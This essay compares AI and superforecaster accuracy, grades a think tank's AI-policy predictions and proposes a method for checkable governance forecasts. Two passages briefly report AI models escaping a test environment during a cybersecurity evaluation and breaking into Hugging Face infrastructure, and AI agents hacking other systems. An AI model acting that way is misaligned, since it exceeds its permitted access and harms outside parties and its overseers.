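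In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best large language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on the benchmark's market questions.

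"Indistinguishable" here means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered later questions. The institute therefore has to adjust statistically for difficulty. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

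Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. The company has a commercial interest, but the Good Judgment Project's finding on teams supports its argument.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and machines answer the same questions at about the same time. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions in the spring 2026 round and could discuss them with each other. The site hid their forecasts from the machines. It chose the ten best machines by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. It then combined the forecasts within each team.

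For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 × ln(machine team's probability ÷ professional team's probability). Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Period | Average score | Machines' probability for the outcome, relative to professionals' |
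|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every machine, compared with nine in the spring.

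Adding more machines to the team made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, which means that, on average, it gave the actual outcome about 89% of the probability the professionals gave it. A combined forecast is better than the average member's, but a few good forecasters can beat a large crowd that includes many poor ones.

Open competitions show similar results. In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines compete each season on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that humans took the first two places in the spring and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August machines held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first place. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with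 Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

Luck matters a lot over only fifty questions, and few of the people or machines in the spring top ten were there again in the summer. But the results from ForecastBench, the professional contest and the Cup all show that the best machines are about as good as the best people on short-term questions with clear answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander put ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialised systems in November.

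### Whether the scores reward copying market prices

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, and a model could do quite well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. If the best systems mostly copy these prices, their scores are weak evidence of how well they would forecast the fate of a proposed law that no market covers.

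*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts with market prices. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so copying the market price on the day the forecasts were due would score exactly zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

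Dominus describes the 442 forecasters as worse than the price they had been shown, which is slightly unfair. They saw a price ten days older than the one used in the scoring, and copying it would have scored about 0.008 worse than the newer price. On the public leaderboard, 88% of entries did no better than the newer price and 75% did no better than the older one. Most AI forecasters would therefore have improved their scores by copying exactly the price they saw.

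Copying alone can't produce the best scores. A copier could get no better than zero, while Cassi's system scored −0.022 and the superforecasters −0.017. Dominus judges these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 market questions, and they had also seen the prices.

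ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On its 100-point index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% earns 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. The results show how weak a simple chatbot can be without the market price, but they don't show how well Cassi's system would do without it, because the basic models lack the leading systems' research tools.

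Good Judgment also reports on a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Markets are unusually hard to beat on interest rates, though, because traders have so much money at stake.

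### Questions without a market or an early answer

The price of a forecast has fallen much more than its accuracy has improved. Alexander used an AI system to estimate the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the exact wording. A horizon-scanning team could easily afford a forecast like this for every item on its long list. But the agreement between the three forecasts doesn't show that they are right, since they may all have started from the same evidence and assumptions.

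Machines have much less of a record on long-term questions and on conditional ones, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. It is also unclear how much more they can improve on short-term questions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The small change between the spring and summer contests fits that view, but the machines had only just caught up, and two seasons are too few to show whether they have reached a limit.

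Alexander also asked the two systems to estimate the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. A government that would start preparing at 2% would act on the second estimate but not the first. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, disregarded both estimates because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had been shown to be accurate. He admits that it looks bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they conflict with his own view.

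## How labelled predictions about AI policy have fared

Forecasting tournaments have scored many predictions of what AI will be able to do, but far fewer of how governments will regulate it. Predictions about AI policy that carry confidence ratings are rarer still, and only one publisher, the Takshashila Institution, appears to have graded its own. Its report *State of AI Governance, 2024*, published on 16 April 2025, made 11 predictions for the coming year and gave a confidence rating for each (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Goswami and colleagues graded all 11 in the institute's next report and briefly explained each grade.

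### The Takshashila scorecard

The table shortens the predictions and gives the labels from the original report.

| Prediction | Label | Institute's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in regulation will no longer be relevant | High | Partly accurate |
| Investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure will increase | High | Accurate |
| China and the EU will continue to push open models | High | Accurate |
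| India's subsidised computing capacity will be underused | High | Not accurate |
| Governments will continue to put innovation before accountability | Moderate | Accurate |
| US chip restrictions on China will not escalate further | Moderate | Partly accurate |
| US federal rules on AI safety and bias will lapse or weaken | Moderate | Accurate |
| A few companies will withhold AI products from the EU | Moderate | Accurate |
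| The US "Diffusion Framework" will not stop advanced Chinese models | Moderate | Partly accurate |
| India will focus on harmful online content | Moderate | Accurate |
| "Chief Responsible AI Officer" will become a new corporate role | Moderate | Partly accurate |

Goswami and colleagues' scorecard lists the chip prediction as "High", but Reddy and colleagues had rated it "Moderate". This is probably a copying mistake, since it makes the institute's "High" label look slightly worse. With the scorecard's labels, two of the five "High" predictions were accurate, two were partly accurate and one was wrong. Four of the six "Moderate" predictions were accurate and two were partly accurate. If a partly accurate prediction counts as half, the "High" predictions score 60% and the "Moderate" ones 83%. With the original labels, the four "High" predictions score 63% and the seven "Moderate" ones 79%.

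The "Moderate" predictions did better on both counts, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose the labels contained no information and "High" had been assigned to five of the 11 predictions at random. In 262 of the 462 possible assignments, or 57%, the two groups' shares of fully accurate predictions would differ by at least as much as they do on the scorecard. This 57% is the p-value from Fisher's exact test. With the original labels the p-value is 100%, because 50% against 57% is the smallest gap that six accurate predictions out of 11 could produce.

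The scorecard covers too few predictions to show that the labels are worthless. The institute gives no percentages for them, but even if "High" meant an 80% chance, two or fewer of four "High" predictions would come true about 18% of the time. Comparing the labels reliably would take about 80 predictions under each one.

### Three grades that depend on the wording

Compute thresholds limit a rule to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's AI order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. One prediction was that such thresholds would lose their relevance. Goswami and colleagues called it partly accurate because President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

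Trump's revocation can't count as a success for the prediction because it came first. Reddy and colleagues mention it in their report and attribute it to Trump's own AI order, which *U.S. AI Action Plan* (Yadav and Sarma, 2025) dates to 23 January 2025, 12 weeks before the institute published its predictions. The EU kept its threshold, and in September 2025 California passed a law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, that uses the 10^26 figure. A strict grader would therefore mark the prediction wrong. But the prediction also includes the milder statement that the effectiveness of thresholds "might be challenged", and a lenient grader who relied on those words could hardly mark it wrong.

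The prediction about chips was based on the claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the newest chips less important. The prediction was right about the outcome, but Goswami and colleagues found that restrictions had eased for diplomatic and economic reasons, and they called it partly accurate. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) dates the formal change to 13 January 2026, when officials began to review such exports case by case instead of presuming that they would refuse them.

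A strict grader could still object that restrictions tightened during the year. Nvidia disclosed on 15 April 2025, the day before the predictions came out, that it needed a licence to sell its less powerful H20 chip to China. The US government relented in the summer. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, includes 2025 among the years in which the United States strengthened its chip controls, although some of that strengthening happened in January, before the predictions. The grade depends on whether "will not escalate further" describes the whole year or only its end, and on whether a measure disclosed one day before publication counts as "further".

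Reddy and colleagues predicted that federal rules on AI safety and bias would be scrapped or "watered down significantly", and that private firms would be driving safety by the end of the year. Goswami and colleagues graded the prediction accurate. They again cited the end of Biden's order, which was already known, but some of their other evidence is newer. They report that the national standards institute is removing guidance on bias from its framework for managing AI risks, and that the White House has issued guidance on "Preventing Woke AI". A strict grader would give the prediction half a point, because the part about private firms did less well. Goswami and colleagues write that safety now depends on state laws as well as companies, and they count more than 70 AI-related laws passed in at least 27 states in 2025.

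Changing these three grades moves the overall score by 23 percentage points:

| Grading | "High" (4) | "Moderate" (7) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's grades | 63% | 79% | 73% |
| Lenient on all three | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Strict on all three | 50% | 64% | 59% |

A fourth prediction arguably deserves no grade, because it can be read as conditional on the Diffusion Framework staying in place. This rule, from Biden's last days in office, limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so it could not have stopped Chinese models.

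### Five predictions for 2026

The table shows how five of Goswami and colleagues' 15 predictions for 2026 stood in early December.

| Prediction | Label | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to weaken the EU's AI Act will continue | High | Accurate |
| Chinese labs will continue to dominate rankings of open-weight models | High | Accurate |
| Legal battles between Washington and the states will define AI governance, which will move towards light federal regulation | High | Partly accurate at best |
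| China will continue to balance self-reliance and competitiveness, for example by exempting some large companies from a ban on US chips | Moderate | Accurate |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act inconsistently | Low | No clear test |

The prediction about Europe, that pressure on the Act would continue, was very safe, because negotiations on a proposal to simplify the Act were already under way and companies and governments rarely stop lobbying halfway through. The pressure worked, and the EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but Goswami and colleagues had not predicted a delay. A company preparing to comply needed to know how likely a delay was, and it could not learn that from a prediction of continued pressure.

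The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are still Chinese. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also took first place on a web development leaderboard in July, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). This too continued an existing lead.

The American prediction was riskier. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and Goswami and colleagues expected several states to sue, probably including California, Colorado and New York. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that the order can't cancel a state law. Instead, the order tells the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and a task force began this work in January 2026. In mid-2026, State of AI Report was still waiting to see which laws the task force's first lawsuits would target. A serious conflict had begun, but it had not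 clearly become the predicted wave of state lawsuits. Anthropic's experience in June also showed that federal regulation was not uniformly light.

China has approved some imports of the H200 chip, according to Brookings, which fits the prediction about exemptions. But Goswami and colleagues wrote that this policy "is visible" already, so their prediction described the present as much as the future.

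The "Low" prediction, that the FTC would enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act inconsistently, is difficult to interpret. The Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a report. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026. Grading the prediction requires first deciding how much inconsistency is enough. The label is also ambiguous. The institute uses confidence to mean likelihood, so "Low" should mean that the authors thought inconsistent enforcement improbable, and they would be right if the FTC enforced the Act consistently. But they give several reasons to expect inconsistency, including the removal of FTC commissioners, so they may have meant that their evidence was weak.

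These five predictions are not a random sample, so three successes out of five would be a poor estimate of how the whole list will do.

### What the 2026 list left out

None of the institute's 15 predictions covered anything like the US government's use of export controls, on 12 June 2026, against AI models that were already on sale. Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

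The list also omits accidents and governments' reactions to them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office and the public. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

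These are two obvious misses, but calculating a miss rate would require a neutral list of events, such as every binding action on AI by the US government and the EU that year. The institute also had to cover four regions and the whole world in 15 predictions, only three of which were specifically about the United States.

The June order was sudden, but it fit a pattern. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how export controls spread from chips and chipmaking equipment to cloud computing, and then in 2026 to Anthropic's models. Reddy and colleagues had themselves noted in April 2025 that the Diffusion Framework covered the weights of advanced models. An author could have listed the risk that controls would reach models already in use, though they could not have known the date or the company.

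Such a warning could have been worthwhile even if the event was fairly unlikely. Suppose a company would lose €500,000 if its main AI model became unavailable for three weeks, and could avoid the loss by paying €20,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of losing the model is above 4% a year. A list of only the events its writers expect will leave out most risks with probabilities this low.

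### Whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act was an AI law

Crowd forecasts avoid some of these problems because someone writes the resolution criteria before the forecasting starts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed, collected predictions from several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public. One of its questions was whether the United States would enact a law substantively regulating AI before 1 January 2026. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance, and the question resolved "no".

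That result depended on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. Goswami and colleagues call it the only major federal AI legislation of the year. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required a law to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements such as prohibited uses, and go beyond general technology regulation. The Act mentions artificial intelligence in its definition of a fake image and makes publishing such images a crime. Someone applying only these criteria could reasonably have counted the Act.

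Both houses of Congress had already passed the bill, and the question's background text explains that it concerns the publication of AI-generated content and does not directly regulate AI systems. Forecasters therefore knew that it would not count. If it had counted and they had still said 1%, their Brier score would have been 0.98, close to the worst possible, instead of 0.0001. If a think tank had predicted "Congress will pass an AI law in 2025" without defining "AI law", the prediction could have been judged a success or a failure depending on the definition used.

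Late in the year, Metaculus users also put the chance of a federal bill on AI regulation at 1% (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). Both crowds were right, but the question was easy because Congress passes few major technology laws in any year. A forecast of no change would have done just as well.

### Forecasting what the executive will do

RAND asked forecasters whether new export controls on advanced chips, cloud computing or model weights would take effect between May and December 2025. This proved much harder to forecast than legislation, and the crowd was far less sure earlier in the year than in its final forecast of 5%. No qualifying controls appeared, so the final forecast looks almost as good as the one on legislation.

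| Date in 2025 | New AI law | New export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | 4% | 55% |
| Summer | 1% (June) | 56% (July) |
| Early December | 1% | 10% |
| Final forecast | 1% | 5% |

The earlier figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's records of individual users' forecasts, which also show how much the crowd's forecast had changed since each one. *Forecasted Questions* (2025) gives the May figure for export controls, a second record gives the July figure, and a third gives the May figure for legislation.

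On export controls, the crowd's Brier score would have been about 0.31 in July, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and 0.0025 at the end. Most of that improvement came as the deadline approached. Comparing a think tank's April prediction with the final forecast would be unfair to the think tank, and a company that had to plan in July couldn't have used December's forecast.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* also can't be used to judge the institute's prediction about chips. The prediction was only about China, and the question excluded measures aimed at a single country, so tighter restrictions on China alone would not have changed the answer.

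The same kind of detail affected three crowd questions that came close to the events of June 2026:

- In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), 93 forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the United States would restrict foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026. The order came more than five months after the deadline.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on frontier AI up to 31 July 2026, but they had to apply broadly and not just to one company. An order directed at Anthropic's models would probably not qualify.
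- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, from a prediction market that uses play money, stood at 26% in May 2026. The Commerce Department's action was neither a statute nor an executive order.

Forecasters could have answered all three questions well without warning anyone. The criteria were precise, and each exclusion was reasonable on its own. But a reader who took the 1.9% to mean that the government would not interfere with foreign access to AI models would have been badly misled.

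Even the end of a rule can be hard to date. The Diffusion Framework formally took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. The Commerce Department then announced that it would not enforce the rule. Goswami and colleagues describe it as rescinded, but when RAND wrote its question about frontier AI in November, the department had not completed the formal steps to rescind it. In December 2024, Metaculus users answering *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* had put the chance of new controls at 75%. Whether a rule that formally took effect but was never enforced should count as a "yes" depends on how the question defines "enact".

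### Other audits of AI policy predictions

The closest comparison with the Takshashila scorecard is the State of AI Report, which has graded 69 of its own predictions. It reports an overall success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit. Its predictions have no confidence labels, so they can't show whether labels work, but they can be sorted by subject.

Fourteen of the 69 predictions fall under "policy" or "geopolitics". Five were hits, five were partial hits and four were misses, which gives a score of 36%, or 54% with half credit for partial hits. The other 55 predictions scored 51%, or 58% with half credit. Fourteen predictions are too few to show that policy is harder to forecast than other aspects of AI. State of AI Report says it has been better at predicting what AI companies would do than what governments and dealmakers would do within a year. Yet the six "policy" predictions from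 its reports for 2018 to 2024 scored 67% with half credit, better than its average.

Some of the partial grades are generous. In 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that a generative AI company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election. It graded this prediction a partial hit, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time", although no investigation had begun.

State of AI Report graded another prediction a partial hit, contradicting a rule it had announced only months before. In 2025 it predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* said that lower-court rulings might justify a partial hit, but that the prediction would be a miss if the lawsuits didn't reach the Supreme Court in time. State of AI Report found no Supreme Court ruling and cited no lower-court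 decision, but still graded the prediction a partial hit. Trump's order was the more likely half of the prediction, since a case seldom passes through several courts within a year.

No published study appears to have scored AI policy forecasts as a separate category. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, not laws. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has left an archive of 298 scored questions, with the crowd's probabilities over time, but no separate result for AI policy. A researcher could pick out the AI policy questions and score the crowd's forecasts at fixed points, such as six months before each deadline. This would probably be the easiest way to improve on the current evidence.

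The shortage is partly because governance questions are hard to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a forum post, describes an attempt to write a question on whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, many of which proved too vague. Anthropic, for instance, had promised security that would make it "unlikely" that certain attackers could steal its models, without saying what probability that meant.

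### Which predictions were easy

All six of the institute's accurate predictions for 2025 described something that had already begun. Governments were already paying for their own AI infrastructure, Chinese and European developers were releasing open models, and the US government was dismantling Biden's rules. India had issued advice on labelling deepfakes in 2024, and Apple and Meta had withheld AI products from the EU that year. Three other predictions, none of them fully accurate, needed something new to happen: thresholds becoming irrelevant, Indian computing capacity going unused, and a new executive role spreading through companies. The remaining two were that American restrictions would not escalate or would not succeed.

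This way of sorting the predictions relies on hindsight, and it is a little unfair to the one about Europe. Reddy and colleagues also wrote that companies' reluctance to release products "might lead to a milder enforcement" of the AI Act, and seven months later the Commission proposed to simplify it. They anticipated the direction of European policy before the formal proposal, although they said only "might", so a different outcome would not have proved them wrong.

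Scheduled steps in AI policy have been less dependable than their legal dates suggest. The Diffusion Framework collapsed within days of its compliance date, Colorado postponed its AI Act to the end of June 2026, and the EU moved its own deadlines. An author who lists a legal deadline still has to estimate the chance that it will hold.

Sudden executive decisions are harder to predict, and crowds have underestimated them before. At a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, forecasters and AI specialists gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. Biden imposed such a requirement by executive order that October, and Trump revoked the order 15 months later, both without a vote in Congress. The 15% was the median of only about five or six forecasts, and one surprise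 doesn't prove it wrong. But anyone who had set the possibility aside for a few years would have had to deal with it within months.

Reactions to accidents are hard to forecast because nobody knows when an accident will happen. The workshop's participants therefore made conditional forecasts. They gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. They defined a moderate catastrophe as one serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official in one of five major powers. State of AI Report made a similar prediction in 2025, that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. It scored this as partly correct because the UN Security Council discussed the risks of AI in September 2026, though not in response to an attack. The institute's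 15 predictions for 2026 included no conditional forecast of this kind, so its readers had none to consult when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

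## How to write a scan of AI governance that can be checked

Many disputes over grading AI policy predictions come from loose wording, which an author can fix before publication. The procedure here starts by identifying a decision that depends on the forecast and ends with outsiders grading the result. Researchers have tested some steps, such as combining several people's forecasts, but nobody appears to have compared whole scans written this way with ordinary ones.

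One question runs through the steps as an example: will the EU again postpone its duties for high-risk AI before they apply?

### The duties and the first delay

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties were scheduled to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I systems.

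The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the first deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

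The Commission had wanted the duties to apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so any further delay needs another law, which makes the question much easier to grade.

### Start from a decision

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it can start its compliance work in January or July 2027. If it starts in January and the EU postpones the duties, it will waste €100,000. If it waits until July and the EU doesn't postpone them, the rush will cost an extra €200,000. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of a postponement is above two-thirds.

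The company therefore needs to know whether the probability is above or below 67%, and the difference between 25% and 30% does not affect its choice. It also needs a forecast about the date itself, because a forecast of continued pressure on the Act would not settle that choice.

A published scan has many readers, and its author will know only a few of their decisions. An easy way to choose the questions is to ask five or six typical readers what they have to decide in the coming year.

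### Keep two lists

A watch list contains issues that deserve attention, with no claim that they will happen, while a forecast list contains claims that graders will score. If an author mixes the two, they can count the items that happen as successful predictions and excuse the rest as mere calls for attention.

The future of the EU's digital laws belongs on the watch list because it is too early to forecast the outcome precisely. The Commission is reviewing the laws' combined effect in a "digital fitness check", which the European Parliament (2026) describes as the second step of a simplification that began with the omnibus. German industry has asked the Commission to move the duties for AI in products from the AI Act to the laws on each product, according to *Digital Fitness Check*. The scan's author can name the event that would move the issue to the forecast list, such as a formal proposal.

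The postponement question has a deadline and an official record, so it can go on the forecast list now.

### Write the grading rule before the estimate

"Postponed again" could cover several kinds of relief:

- a later date for every use in Annex III, or only for some
- a longer grace period for systems already on sale
- a transfer of the duties to another law
- a decision by the authorities not to enforce the duties

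These are realistic possibilities, and the omnibus already contains two of them. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. The omnibus also moves most of the requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery rules, which should include them by August 2028.

A simple rule is to count only a later start date that covers at least five of the eight areas in Annex III. A delay for recruitment software alone would then count as a "no", although it would matter a great deal to the company in the example. Any precise rule has gaps like this, so a reader with a narrow interest may need a narrower question.

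The two start dates need separate questions. Otherwise graders would have to decide what to do if the EU moved one and kept the other.

The rule should also name its source, because even official pages give different dates for the same event. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says the Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus on 29 May 2026. But the Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote on 16 June, and the law dates the Council's decision to 29 June. For the next delay, graders can rely on the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

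### Begin from a base rate

A forecaster who starts with AI news will probably give too much weight to the latest headline. Starting with how often similar events have happened guards against this, but the forecaster has to decide which events count as similar.

The EU has already postponed the high-risk duties once, so the table lists six laws that also had a first delay. It shows whether the EU postponed each law's delayed duties again before they applied. Some major digital laws, including the EU's data protection law, are a poor comparison because they started on their original dates.

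| Law | First delay | Second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Financial trading (MiFID II) | January 2017 to January 2018 | No |
| Information sheets for small investors | December 2016 to January 2018 | No |
| Medical devices | May 2020 to May 2021 | No |
| Products linked to deforestation | December 2024 to December 2025 | Yes, to December 2026 |
| Sustainability reporting, second group of companies | Financial year 2025 to 2027 | No |
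| Harm in companies' supply chains | July 2027 to July 2028 | Yes, to July 2029 |

The base rate depends heavily on which of these laws the forecaster includes and how they count a delay:

| Comparison class | Second delays | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, deforestation and sustainability reporting | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| All six laws | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| First delay before 2024 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
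| First delay in 2024 or later | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| All six, counting other major relief | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The last row includes two kinds of relief that didn't change the start date. In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, instead of 2024. It also exempted most of the companies in the second group from sustainability reporting. Neither would count as a postponement under the grading rule for the AI Act, so the forecaster shouldn't use the 67% in that row.

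The 67% figure for recent laws is harder to dismiss, because those delays came from the same drive to cut regulation as the omnibus. But the EU first postponed sustainability reporting and the supply-chain duties in a single law, so the three cases are closer to two independent ones.

Even the rate for all six laws is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 78%. The sample may also be biased, because laws with repeated delays get more news coverage and are easier to remember. A more careful forecaster would search the Official Journal for every amendment that moved a start date. Until someone does, one-third is a reasonable starting estimate, though the recent cases suggest it may be too low.

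### Adjust for present facts

The best reason to expect another delay is that most of the standards are still unpublished. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament's timeline lists the rest as in development. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several were not expected until April 2027, which would leave companies less than eight months to apply them.

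adamleonsmith, in *What happened*, attributes the slow work to the complexity of the standards, the need for agreement in a very large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covers. A later deadline removes none of these causes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the omnibus bought time without repairing the Act, in which case the arguments for the first delay could return in 2027.

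Ten governments, including those of Germany and France, also asked for more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. They asked before the omnibus delayed the deadlines, so their request is weak evidence that they want another delay.

The Commission is, however, preparing for the new date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission published a draft template for an assessment that some users of high-risk AI must complete from 2 December 2027. The Commission also planned non-binding guidelines in case the standards were late, partly, according to CADE, to reduce pressure for further postponements. In the omnibus, legislators told the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". That is a statement of intent, and the EU has failed to keep to its own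 timetable for this law before.

The political mood is harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises more simplification but also lists AI agents that hacked other systems among the year's shocks. Campaigners have used such incidents to demand full enforcement of the rules on the most powerful models. Those rules are separate from the duties on recruitment software, so the EU could easily tighten one set while delaying the other.

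A second delay will remain possible until late in 2027. The EU postponed sustainability reporting in about seven weeks in 2025, so a proposal in September 2027 could still succeed. At the pace of the omnibus, which took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, the Commission would have to propose the delay by late March 2027.

Breaking the question into parts makes these judgements easier to examine. Bosse and colleagues found that AI forecasters improved their Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 when they worked through subquestions first. For this question, the forecaster might give a 30% chance that the Commission proposes a delay in time, and an 80% chance that legislators then pass it before the deadline. Legislators passed every delay in the table in time, but failed proposals are easier to overlook, so 80% is safer than 95%.

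0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

Legislators might also add a delay to a bill on another subject, which brings the total to about 25%. The estimate is below the one-third base rate mainly because no proposal appears to have been published yet and the Commission is still preparing for December 2027.

The August 2028 date is more likely to move, with a chance of perhaps 35%, because there is more time to change it and industry is pressing for changes to the rules on products. The chance that at least one date moves must be between 35% and 60%. It is probably near 40%, because a law that postponed the first date would likely postpone the second too.

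### Combine forecasts and rate the evidence separately

Other forecasters should make their estimates before they see the first forecaster's estimate. Suppose four colleagues give 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. With the first forecaster's 25%, the median is 25% and the mean is 33%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median of a group was much more accurate than its typical member, but that group was far larger and more varied than five colleagues, who may all make the same mistake if they read the same newsletter.

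The author should still ask the person who said 70% for their reason. If they used a different comparison class, the others have probably considered it already. If they have seen a draft proposal, everyone should estimate again.

The confidence rating then describes how well founded the 25% is. The dates and legal texts are well documented, but the rating should be "low" because the base rate comes from six cases that point in different directions, and one announcement could change the estimate completely.

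### The finished entry

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | The EU will again postpone its duties for the high-risk AI systems in Annex III before they apply. |
| Probability | 25%, as of 5 December 2026 |
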